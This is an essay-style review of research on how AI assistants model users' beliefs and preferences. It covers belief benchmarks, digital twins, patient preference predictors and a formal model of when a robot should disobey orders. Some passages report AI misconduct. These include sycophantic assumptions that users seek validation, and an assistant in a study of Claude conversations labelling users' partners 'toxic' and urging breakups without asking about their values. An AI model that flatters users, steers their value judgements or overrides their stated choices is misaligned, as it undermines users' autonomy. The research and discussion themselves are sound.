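People rarely tell an assistant what they believe and then ask whether they believe it. If someone did, a correction might be more useful than a yes. A user who thinks she uses only 10% of her brain gains little from hearing her opinion repeated, and she may be better off learning that it's a myth. On this view, KaBLE penalizes models for making helpful corrections.

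The oddness of the question can't explain the results, however, because it's just as odd to ask whether Mary believes what the previous sentence says she believes, and newer models get that right 95% of the time. The question is also just as odd when the belief is true. The point about helpfulness is stronger, because the user is there to benefit from a correction and Mary isn't. But a reply can confirm that the user holds the belief and correct it in the next sentence. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, told Science Media Centre Spain that an assistant should first recognize the speaker's state of mind and then, if appropriate, check the fact.

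A model can be good both at saying what a user believes and at judging whether such beliefs are true. In Nguyen and Salim's tests, before any intervention, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 97.4% of questions about what the user believed and on 90.6% of questions about whether the same kinds of claim were true. The multiple-choice format also allows a model to do both, since it can explain the user's error in its reasoning and still pick "yes".

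More natural requests depend on the same ability. Zou told Dolan that a tutor has to identify a student's confusion to clear it up. Nguyen and Salim mention note-taking and emotional support, where a user may want the assistant to keep track of what she said or quote it back. Someone preparing a talk on popular myths might ask for a paragraph about what she used to believe, and a lecture on neuroscience wouldn't help her. The benchmarks don't show how often assistants fail at requests like these, because KaBLE tests isolated questions and the follow-up covers only a single turn of conversation. Telling an assistant never to check facts would be an unwise fix because, as Nguyen and Salim warn, it could also suppress corrections that users need.

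### Closed models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published KaBLE results for any closed model released in 2026. The models named on Suzgun and colleagues' public leaderboard, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models and say these may behave differently. The 64.4% for GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence about the assistants most people use now.

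The closest substitute is a study of sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence could be true but that nobody could sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including the closed model Claude Haiku 5.5, whether sentences like this made sense. Most ranked them as people do, below ordinary sentences and above flat contradictions, and the one exception was Haiku with reasoning switched on.

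The models also accepted such a sentence far more often when the speaker was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet, which doesn't commit her to believing it. Although this looks like sensitivity to what speakers believe, each model's answers to two related questions didn't match: what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and what state of mind a given sentence revealed. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time.

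## Digital twins and the limits of self-knowledge

A user is a good authority on what she believes, but a weaker one on why she took her last job, how she would feel after moving abroad, or whether she is clever. Psychologists have spent half a century measuring the limits of self-knowledge, and their results raise the possibility that another person, or a system, could know her better than she knows herself. The leading candidate for such a system is a digital twin, a language model that receives data about one person and answers questions as that person would. Twins can predict a good share of people's answers, but it is much harder to show that they are right where the person is wrong.

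### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of experiments, including the stocking experiment, in which shoppers' choices depended on position but nobody mentioned it. In another, 81 male students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

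People also reported influences that had made no detectable difference. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on how moved the readers said they were, yet 86% of those who saw the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had read the scene without it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people pick a plausible cause for their responses, using theories about people that an outsider would also use, rather than observing the actual cause.

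This undermines a user's authority over her own reasons without giving that authority to anyone else. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned the same theories, so its explanation of why she liked a novel may be wrong in the same way as hers. Even the researchers were poor at predicting what would influence people. They chose stimuli whose effects they expected people to misjudge, but most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people.

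Nisbett and Wilson admit that a student who credited his mother's detergent may have named a more important cause than the word pair, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its quality could be right that it looked better made to her, even if its position made it look that way.

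*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that caught people giving reasons that couldn't be true. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed is included. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces were dissimilar. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the swapped-in face had, which couldn't have been why they chose the other one. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as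 confident, detailed and emotional as those of genuine choices.

Participants had little at stake in a photograph of a stranger, so the result may apply only to weak preferences. The result still matters for an assistant that keeps notes on past conversations. If the assistant wrongly tells a user that she prefers window seats, she may agree and even explain why.

### Predicting one's own feelings

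Many requests to an assistant rest on a forecast, such as that a bigger flat or a new job will make the user happier. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that people are good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but commonly overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. It calls this error the impact bias. In one study, college students were randomly assigned to desirable or undesirable dormitories and expected the assignment to make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but by then the two groups were almost equally happy.

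One cause is that people picture the event and forget everything else that will occupy them. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will explain a disappointment away. In a further study, people didn't expect the number of interviewers to affect how upset they would be at failing to get a desirable job. But ten minutes after the rejection, those turned down by a single interviewer were less upset than those turned down by a whole team, since one interviewer is easier to dismiss as a jerk.

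A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual students would have predicted their happiness better than they did by telling each of them that the dormitory would hardly affect it. So a system can predict a person's feelings better than that person can, using only knowledge of people in general.

The twin might also share some of her errors. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. Predictions based on last year's answers rest on the same assumption unless the twin's designers allow for change.

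### What friends see

Self-ratings of personality are useful for research because other people can rate the same person. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, their friends and strangers, then gave the people being rated behavioural tests to provide a standard that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The tests supported her predictions that people would judge themselves more accurately than others would on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others would be more accurate on traits that are very good or bad to have, such as intellect. On extraversion, which is easy to see and fairly neutral, all three kinds of rater did about equally well.

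In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire notes that people close to someone often rated her more favourably than she rated herself, but they still rated cleverer people above less clever ones. Self-ratings of traits like cleverness had almost no relation to reality. Vanity doesn't explain this, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

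Studies of everyday behaviour have found something similar. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Vazire and Mehl, compared people's ratings of themselves, and close others' ratings of them, with measurements of what they did over four days. Close others were about as accurate as the people themselves. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Vazire says her studies show that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. However, *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted a person's behaviour better than the person did in nearly every comparison, including how assertive the person would later be in a laboratory.

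These friends had watched the person behave. An assistant usually has only her messages, which show how she writes and what she chooses to say about herself, so it lacks much of the evidence that gives friends their advantage.

### From Facebook Likes to digital twins

A system can get behavioural evidence from other records. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used Facebook Likes to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the scores, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The "humans" in the title were other people, and accuracy was measured against the participants' own answers about themselves.

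Language models made it possible to predict a person's answers to almost any question. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and asked it to answer a long social survey as each person would. The model's answers matched about 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's headline result of 85%.

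Toubia and colleagues built a larger public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), from the answers of about 2,000 people to some 500 questions. Their digital twins predicted people's answers to questions held back from the model with 71.72% accuracy, while people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

### This person or the average person

A digital twin can score well without any information specific to the individual. If 70 in 100 people answer yes to a question, a system that predicts yes for everyone is 70% accurate. In Park and colleagues' study, agents given only demographic facts, such as age and political ideology, scored about 71%. Interviews raised the score on the same scale by about 14 points, to 85%.

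Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, separated the two kinds of knowledge by calculating correlations both within each person's answers and across people on each question. Suppose a survey asks people to rate holidays, queues and tax forms out of five, and a twin answers 5, 2 and 1 for everybody. The twin's answers will correlate well with almost any one person's, because nearly everyone likes holidays more than tax forms, but they don't show who minds queues more than others do. Zhang and Ma ran six models on 17 tasks from Toubia and colleagues' data and got overall accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%. The correlations within a person's answers were medium to large. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce.

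A larger test gave a similar result. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2. Detailed personal data made the twins better at predicting how people differed, but barely improved their predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

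Some of the twins' errors come from reasoning better than people do. Zhang and Ma checked 16 well-known effects, mostly biases, that had appeared in the human sample. Gemma 4 31B reproduced only five, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, the most humanlike, reproduced 11. People's guesses at the number of African countries usually drift towards whatever number they have just seen, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, for more than 90% of their twins. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse, compared with under 10% of the twins in the five models with reported figures. The twins may be giving the answers people would want to give on reflection, but in that case they describe an idealized user, and anyone acting on their answers over the user's own would need a separate argument for doing so.

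Changing the date or the news in the prompt also had little effect on the twins' accuracy, which stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% for DeepSeek V4-Flash on survey data from the Covid pandemic. More relevant personal data did help. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to personality questions, twins with full survey histories clearly outperformed twins with only demographics.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested personal knowledge most directly in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. For comparison, they ran the same models without the posts and also drew scores at random from the distribution in a large internet sample. The table gives the average error in trait scores, which run from 1 to 5.

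| Trait | Model | With posts | Without posts | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Openness | Gemma 7B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Agreeableness | GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Agreeableness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Neuroticism | Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Every prediction made with posts beats the random draw, but Gemma did slightly better without them. On agreeableness, the posts may mostly have corrected an odd default in Llama, whose large improvement started from predictions far worse than chance. The random draw is also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, its average error is about 1.4 times that of predicting the mean for everyone.

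GPT-4's result for openness shows how an average can mislead. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open. The median user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that describes everyone as open will be nearly right about most of them, but less accurate for the users who differ from the rest, for whom a personal twin would be most useful.

These models are old or small, and the average user supplied only 867 words, so a current model with years of someone's messages could do better. But Zhang and Ma's newer models had far richer data and were still poor at telling people apart.

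### The criterion problem

A twin that predicted a user's answers perfectly would reproduce what she says about herself, including everything she gets wrong. All the accuracy figures above measure agreement with the person's own answers, so a twin's prediction counts as an error whenever it differs from hers. Such a test cannot show that a twin is more accurate about her than she is.

A woman may describe herself as a good listener but constantly interrupt people. A digital twin scored against her self-description would get full marks for calling her a good listener and none for reporting that she interrupts.

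Dividing the twin's score by how consistently people repeat their answers doesn't solve this, because it corrects for random changes in their answers but not for mistakes they make every time. The woman will call herself a good listener again in two weeks, so she counts as perfectly consistent and the observant twin still scores zero.

The scaled score can exceed 100% without showing better self-knowledge. Suppose someone leans towards yes on a question but, through inattention, says no one time in ten. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always says yes will match her 90% of the time, which is a scaled score of about 110% (0.90/0.82). The twin predicts her next answer better than her last answer does, but only because it leaves out her lapses in attention. If her usual answer is false, the twin's answer is false too.

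### Later choices, regret and life outcomes

To show that a digital twin describes a person more accurately than she describes herself, researchers need a standard independent of both the twin and her questionnaire answers. They could have the twin and the person each predict what she will do, then record what she does. Vazire used behavioural tests in this way to compare people's judgements of themselves with their friends' judgements of them, and a twin could take the friends' place. Zhang and Ma instead compare twins with participants' survey answers, and Di Cursi and colleagues compare them with questionnaire scores.

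Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell also tested personality scores against 13 outside criteria, including health, political attitudes and substance use. Scores derived from Likes predicted 12 of these outcomes better than friends' ratings did. They also predicted substance use, field of study, size of social network and activity on Facebook better than participants' own questionnaire scores did. This is evidence that a record of behaviour can hold information that a self-description lacks, but the comparison was only between two sets of personality scores. Nobody asked the participants to predict their own substance use, and they would surely have done better than a formula based on their answers about how organized they are. Some of the outcomes, including substance use, also came from participants' own reports. Likes are themselves activity on Facebook, so it is unsurprising that they predicted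 that activity better.

Asking people later whether they regret a choice is an unreliable test of whether they got what they wanted, because people adapt to what they get. Suppose a system advises one flat, the user prefers another, and researchers ask a year later how she feels about the one she took. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they can't reverse, because they work harder to justify them, even though they would rather keep the option of changing their minds. A user who took the system's flat on a long lease might be content with it for that reason alone. Choice blindness is a related problem. If people will defend a photograph they rejected a few seconds ago, their later approval is weak evidence that a system chose what they wanted.

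A fair test would randomly assign people to follow their own choice or the system's, then compare how satisfied they were later. It should also include a system that uses only data about people in general. In the dormitory study, such a system would have beaten the students' forecasts, so a twin that did the same would not have shown that it captured anything specific to those students. Researchers can rarely randomize people's homes or careers, but they could randomize films, meals or holidays.

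Later choices are easier to record. If a user swore she wouldn't abandon her gym membership, and her twin correctly predicted that she would, that would be evidence no questionnaire could provide that the twin had predicted her behavior better than she had. The twin must not tell her the prediction, because hearing it might cause her to quit, or to keep going to prove it wrong.

### What models assume users want

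An assistant can form a view of its user without a digital twin. When a user asks "did I do something wrong?", it has to guess whether she wants a judgement or comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models for the three most likely descriptions of what is on the user's mind, a method they call Verbalized Assumptions. On requests for personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase. It appeared in more than a quarter of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

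To test such guesses, the researchers asked crowdworkers about 50 of these posts. One group said what kind of support the writer was mainly seeking. The other said what they would expect from an AI system if they asked it the same question. In the first group, 68% of answers were reassurance or emotional support rather than information, compared with 54% in the second. For 48 messages the researchers wrote to seek reassurance indirectly, the figures were 94% and 58%. The models scored these messages high for validation-seeking, averaging above 0.72 out of 1, which fits how people talk to each other better than what they expect from an AI system. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models carry over the habits of human conversation from their training data.

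The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than it looks from the percentages. One group was asked what a writer seeks, and the other what a machine would provide. Someone may want comfort from an assistant without expecting to get it, and Cheng and colleagues note that expectations may not reflect preferences. Even in the AI condition, most answers were reassurance or emotional support. Most importantly, nobody asked the people who wrote the posts. People are well placed to say what they want from their own questions, so the writers' self-reports would have been a good standard here.

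The link between these assumptions and flattery is better supported. The researchers trained probes on two Llama models. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a model's assumption from its internal activity. They then strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity corresponding to each assumption while the models wrote. Weakening the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support made the replies less validating, and lowered an automatic measure of overall quality by at most about 10%. The researchers acknowledge that the patterns might capture features of language that merely accompany the assumptions. The changes had little effect on sycophancy about facts.

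Cheng and colleagues measured several assumptions, including that the user has more information about the situation than the model. GPT-4o reasonably scored this assumption at 0.7 for a message from someone whose boyfriend had deleted all her photos, citing her firsthand knowledge. But strengthening the assumption in the larger Llama model reduced accuracy on trivia questions. Strengthening or weakening it in every conversation would therefore improve some answers and worsen others, and the researchers warn against such uniform changes. They propose letting users see and correct the assumptions, though it is still unknown how people would react to reading that they seem to want reassurance.

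## When to act on a predicted preference instead of a stated one

A user asks a travel assistant for a hotel beside the station, but its record of her past trips suggests that she would enjoy a quiet one outside town. Digital twins don't yet predict individuals well enough to settle such a conflict, and even an accurate prediction wouldn't settle whether the assistant should act on it. Computer scientists at Berkeley have used a simple, solvable model to work out when overruling a person would serve her better.

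### The obedience model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) imagine a person supervising a robot, meaning any autonomous system. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, but only she knows them. It has to infer them from her orders, and she sometimes orders the wrong thing.

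The user's preferences are a list of weights, one for each feature she cares about, such as a hotel's price or its distance from the station. An action's value to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. She is "noisily rational", meaning the probability that she orders an action is proportional to e^(value/β). She therefore orders better actions more often. When β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, her choices become closer to random.

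The robot's obedience is the probability that it does what she orders. Its autonomy advantage is how much more value its action gives her, on average, than the action she ordered. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. The alternative is a robot that estimates her weights from her orders and picks the best action according to that estimate.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot making the best use of its evidence about what a human wants never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys her, and that it does better unless she is perfectly rational. As it sees more of her orders, it comes to obey her only when her order is the best one available. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger if she makes mistakes often, but it learns more slowly because her orders carry less information.

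Suppose a machine serves coffee or tea to a woman who always prefers the same one. The machine isn't told which, and she orders the one she prefers 80% of the time. An obedient machine therefore gives her the right drink 80% of the time. A second machine serves whichever drink she has ordered more often, counting the current order, and obeys her if there is a tie. It always obeys her first two orders. It overrules the third if that order contradicts the first two, which happens 16% of the time. This includes the 12.8% of cases in which she orders correctly twice and then slips, so overruling her is right, and the 3.2% in which she slips twice and then orders correctly, so overruling her is wrong. The difference of 9.6 points raises the machine's accuracy on the third order to 89.6%. By the fifth order, its accuracy is 94.2%. As she places more orders, its accuracy approaches 100% and the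 share of orders it obeys approaches 80%.

### A wrong model of the person

The second machine does well only because she has one fixed favourite. Suppose instead that she prefers coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and places two thirds of her orders in the morning. The machine ignores the time of day, and because coffee makes up 60% of her orders, it ends up serving only coffee. It is then right 67% of the time, whereas a machine that served whatever she ordered would be right 80% of the time.

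Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but eventually reached the full advantage. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features. Digital twins are poor at telling one person from another, so they look more like the machine that doesn't account for the time of day.

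Misjudging how often she orders the wrong drink can also change what a machine serves. Suppose a machine starts out 90% sure that she prefers coffee, and she orders tea. If the machine assumes that she orders correctly 80% of the time, the probability that she prefers tea rises to only 31%, and the machine serves coffee. If it assumes 95%, the probability rises to 68%, and it serves tea. A machine that went only by her orders would serve tea in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this, and also show that a robot that goes only by orders is at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot that estimates preferences. An assistant with a detailed profile of its user resembles the machine that starts out with a belief about her preference, since its decision to overrule her may depend on a guess about how careless she is.

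They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether each order, taken alone, makes sense under some set of preferences that it can represent. If too many don't, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen the others' results after that period. But it wouldn't detect the drinks machine's mistake, because any single order for coffee or tea makes sense for someone who likes that drink.

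Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently, in the long term, when to follow orders, but they favour erring on the side of obedience until robots' models of people are reliable. An assistant has further reasons to obey that the paper's model leaves out. In that model, the robot can't ask questions, the person minds being overruled only if she gets a worse result, and her preferences stay the same whatever the robot does.

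### Patients who cannot answer

An unconscious patient can't state a preference, so in many countries a surrogate, often a close relative, decides by a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that doctors should follow that decision.

Surrogates often mispredict what patients would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is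 inadequate* adds that surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than legally assigned relatives, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. Individual studies disagree about whether discussion helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion with a 29% increase in accuracy.

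As with digital twins, raw accuracy can overstate how well surrogates predict individual choices when most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* studied 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, using the choice of whether to take a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time, but only five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Guessing that everyone would accept would have been right 97.5% of the time.

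In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would start with a large survey of people's characteristics, attitudes and treatment preferences in hypothetical scenarios. It would then use the answers of similar people to estimate the probability that an incapacitated patient would make each choice. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, interviews and health records.

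Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor that uses machine learning, though not a language model. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer data on individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%, slightly above the 68% in Shalowitz's review, but the study tested only one question.

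Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their own when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They suggest that accuracy of about 85%, the headline figure for the interview-based agents described earlier, would far exceed that of most surrogates. That figure isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68%, which is raw accuracy on different questions. The agents' raw accuracy was about 69%.

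### Objections to predicting patients' choices

The personalised version began as an answer to an objection about autonomy. A predictor based on demographics makes the same prediction for two patients of the same age, sex and religion, even if one of them has spent her life arguing against the typical view. Critics say that this fails to respect her, however accurate it is on average. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also argues that decisions should reflect each patient's own values. Personal data answers the objection only if the model uses it. Starke and Jox, two of the Swiss researchers, had earlier warned that a language model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly the personal material counts, and that only testing will show whether this works.

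Other critics doubt the data because people curate what they post online, so a model trained on their posts might learn how they wanted others to see them. Earp and colleagues would also use other sources and let people choose in advance which to include. They add that people also present themselves favourably when planning their care with a doctor. Another proposal is to spend the money instead on advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they still can. A good directive would be better than any prediction, but after decades of effort too few people have written one, and many directives don't address the situation that arises.

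Deciding what the system should predict is harder. In a post for BMJ, researchers planning a resuscitation predictor asked whether to train it on the instructions in a patient's file, those the patient would have wanted, or those that doctor and patient would have agreed on together. Earp and colleagues want treatment to fit a patient's deeper values, even where fear would have led her to refuse it. They wouldn't withhold an intravenous drug because she had a morbid fear of needles. But researchers usually validate a predictor against what competent people say they would choose, so a system that set aside the fear of needles would be counted wrong whenever a frightened person said no.

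Relatives may also find a numerical prediction hard to resist and feel that they must prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave surrogates and doctors responsible for the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests and wouldn't use one. A recurring view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

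### Making up one's mind

A conscious user can decide what to do, and nobody can make that decision by predicting her. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people can speak for many of their attitudes because they form them. *Knowing One's Own Desires* (Webber, 2016) explains how this applies to intentions. A woman asked whether she intends to go to the cinema tonight can't answer by estimating how likely she is to go, because that would be a prediction. She answers by deciding whether to go, which both forms the intention and lets her announce it. Moran calls such a statement an avowal. It commits her, so if she stays at home without a reason, a friend can ask what happened to her plan.

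Suppose a system predicts a 92% chance that a user will accept a job in another city. She can't decide by reading the number, because it estimates a decision she hasn't made yet. If she treats it as settling the matter, she is predicting her choice as an observer would instead of making it. If an assistant accepts the job on her behalf, it isn't acting on her decision, because she hasn't made one. This would be true even if the prediction were 100%. A surrogate who decides for an unconscious patient doesn't take a decision away from the patient in this way, because the patient can't make one.

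Moran means his account to cover desires too, but it is weaker there. Webber points out that someone may judge it better to cycle to work and still want to drive. Such a person isn't malfunctioning, so the desire can't simply follow from a judgement about what is good. She might work out what she wants by asking what attracts her, but to do that she must already know some of her desires. Webber draws on Jean-Paul Sartre for another way of knowing them, which is to attend to how the world appears to us, since our desires affect that appearance.

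A user who says "I want to cycle" may be reporting an existing desire, announcing a decision, or both. An assistant with a year of her travel records has good evidence about the desire, and it can reasonably doubt that she enjoys cycling if she drives every day. The records also help predict whether she will keep to a decision to cycle tomorrow. But the assistant still has no right to make that decision for her, and when she asks it to plan a cycling route, she has made one.

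### Preferences that take shape in the answer

Sometimes a person has no settled preference until somebody asks. In experiments that began in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one likely to pay a small sum and the other with a small chance of paying a larger one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Their ranking depended on whether they were asked for a choice or a price, so it is hard to say which bet they preferred all along. In the choice-blindness experiment, the people who defended photographs they had just rejected also seem to have worked out their reasons as they spoke.

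Preferences about serious illness are more stable, but they still often change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes for end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Such changes limit how accurate any prediction from old data can be. They don't show that questioning produced the wishes, because illness can change a person's mind.

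If a user forms a preference only while answering a question, a system can predict only what she would say to that particular question. The obedience model leaves this out because it assumes that the person's weights exist before her first order. An assistant that announces its prediction before asking may also make the user more likely to give the predicted answer. Even if the question shapes her answer, it should count for more than the prediction. The answer is hers in a way the prediction isn't, because she can reconsider it, give reasons for it and live by it.

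### Users who hand over the judgement

Some users ask the assistant to decide what they should value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

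Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these problems. The potential for inauthentic value judgements arises when a user delegates moral judgements to the assistant. A moderate case might be a user who regularly asks whether she is a good person, and a severe case might be one who says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance.

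Severe cases of each of the three kinds were rare, appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At least one kind, moderate or severe, appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users who delegated value judgements nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed it. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users considered acceptable.

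The researchers found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a value judgement that wasn't her own. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because they could detect a case only if the user said so in the same conversation. They did find users who regretted their actions, in one group of about 50 instances. These users had sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

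Asking for a moral opinion isn't harmful in itself, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference need not be disempowering. Their classifier is also imprecise. It came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The rates are therefore better for comparing topics than for counting people harmed.

The study still gives a reason to be careful with predicted preferences. In separate data from users who rated their conversations, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more than average. An assistant that learned what users want from such ratings would learn to keep giving verdicts. And if a user adopts the assistant's view of her partner, as Kate adopted her therapist's view of her, a system that predicts her preferences from her messages may be accurate only because those preferences came from the assistant.

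### Offering, asking and acting

An assistant can act on a prediction without asking when the user hasn't said otherwise and a mistake would be minor, visible and easy to undo. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time. If a mistake would take the user 20 minutes to fix, acting without asking wastes two minutes of her time on average, so a ten-second question is well worth asking. If the mistake is a wrong font that she can change in five seconds, the average loss is only half a second, and answering the question would take longer. The 90% should come from tests on this user's own choices rather than an average over all users.

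When a choice matters to the user and she hasn't made it, the assistant should ask her before predicting what she wants. On matters of value, such as whether to end a relationship, it can ask what she would need from a partner before giving an opinion. It should also ask when her request looks like a slip. If she has taken a window seat on 30 flights and now requests an aisle, it can reasonably ask once whether she meant to. Once she confirms, the assistant should book the aisle, even if it expects her to regret it.

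Predictions are most worth offering when they include evidence the user lacks. Someone about to pay more for a bigger flat may be glad to hear that people tend to overestimate how long such a change will please them. The assistant should present this as a finding about people in general, unless it has tested evidence about this user, and let the user decide what to do with it.

When a patient can't be asked and the decision can't wait, doctors and surrogates have better grounds to act on a prediction. They need to know how accurate the prediction is compared with guessing the most common choice, and whether the patient agreed to this use of her data. If she left clear instructions that cover the situation, those come first.

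When a user can say what she wants, an assistant shouldn't override her clear and informed request about her own affairs based on a prediction alone. She can authorize an exception, such as by telling it on Monday to refuse any purchase she tries to make after midnight. If it refuses one on Friday night, it is following her earlier instruction over her later one, and it doesn't need to predict which she would prefer.

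## Lived experience and who gets believed

A user who asks for a cycling route is making a choice about her own life, and the assistant can plan the route she wants. The assistant has more to consider when she writes, "I was passed over for promotion because I am a woman." She is reporting an event she lived through and also explaining why someone else acted as he did. Her experience gave her evidence that the assistant lacks, but much more of it about some parts of her claim than others.

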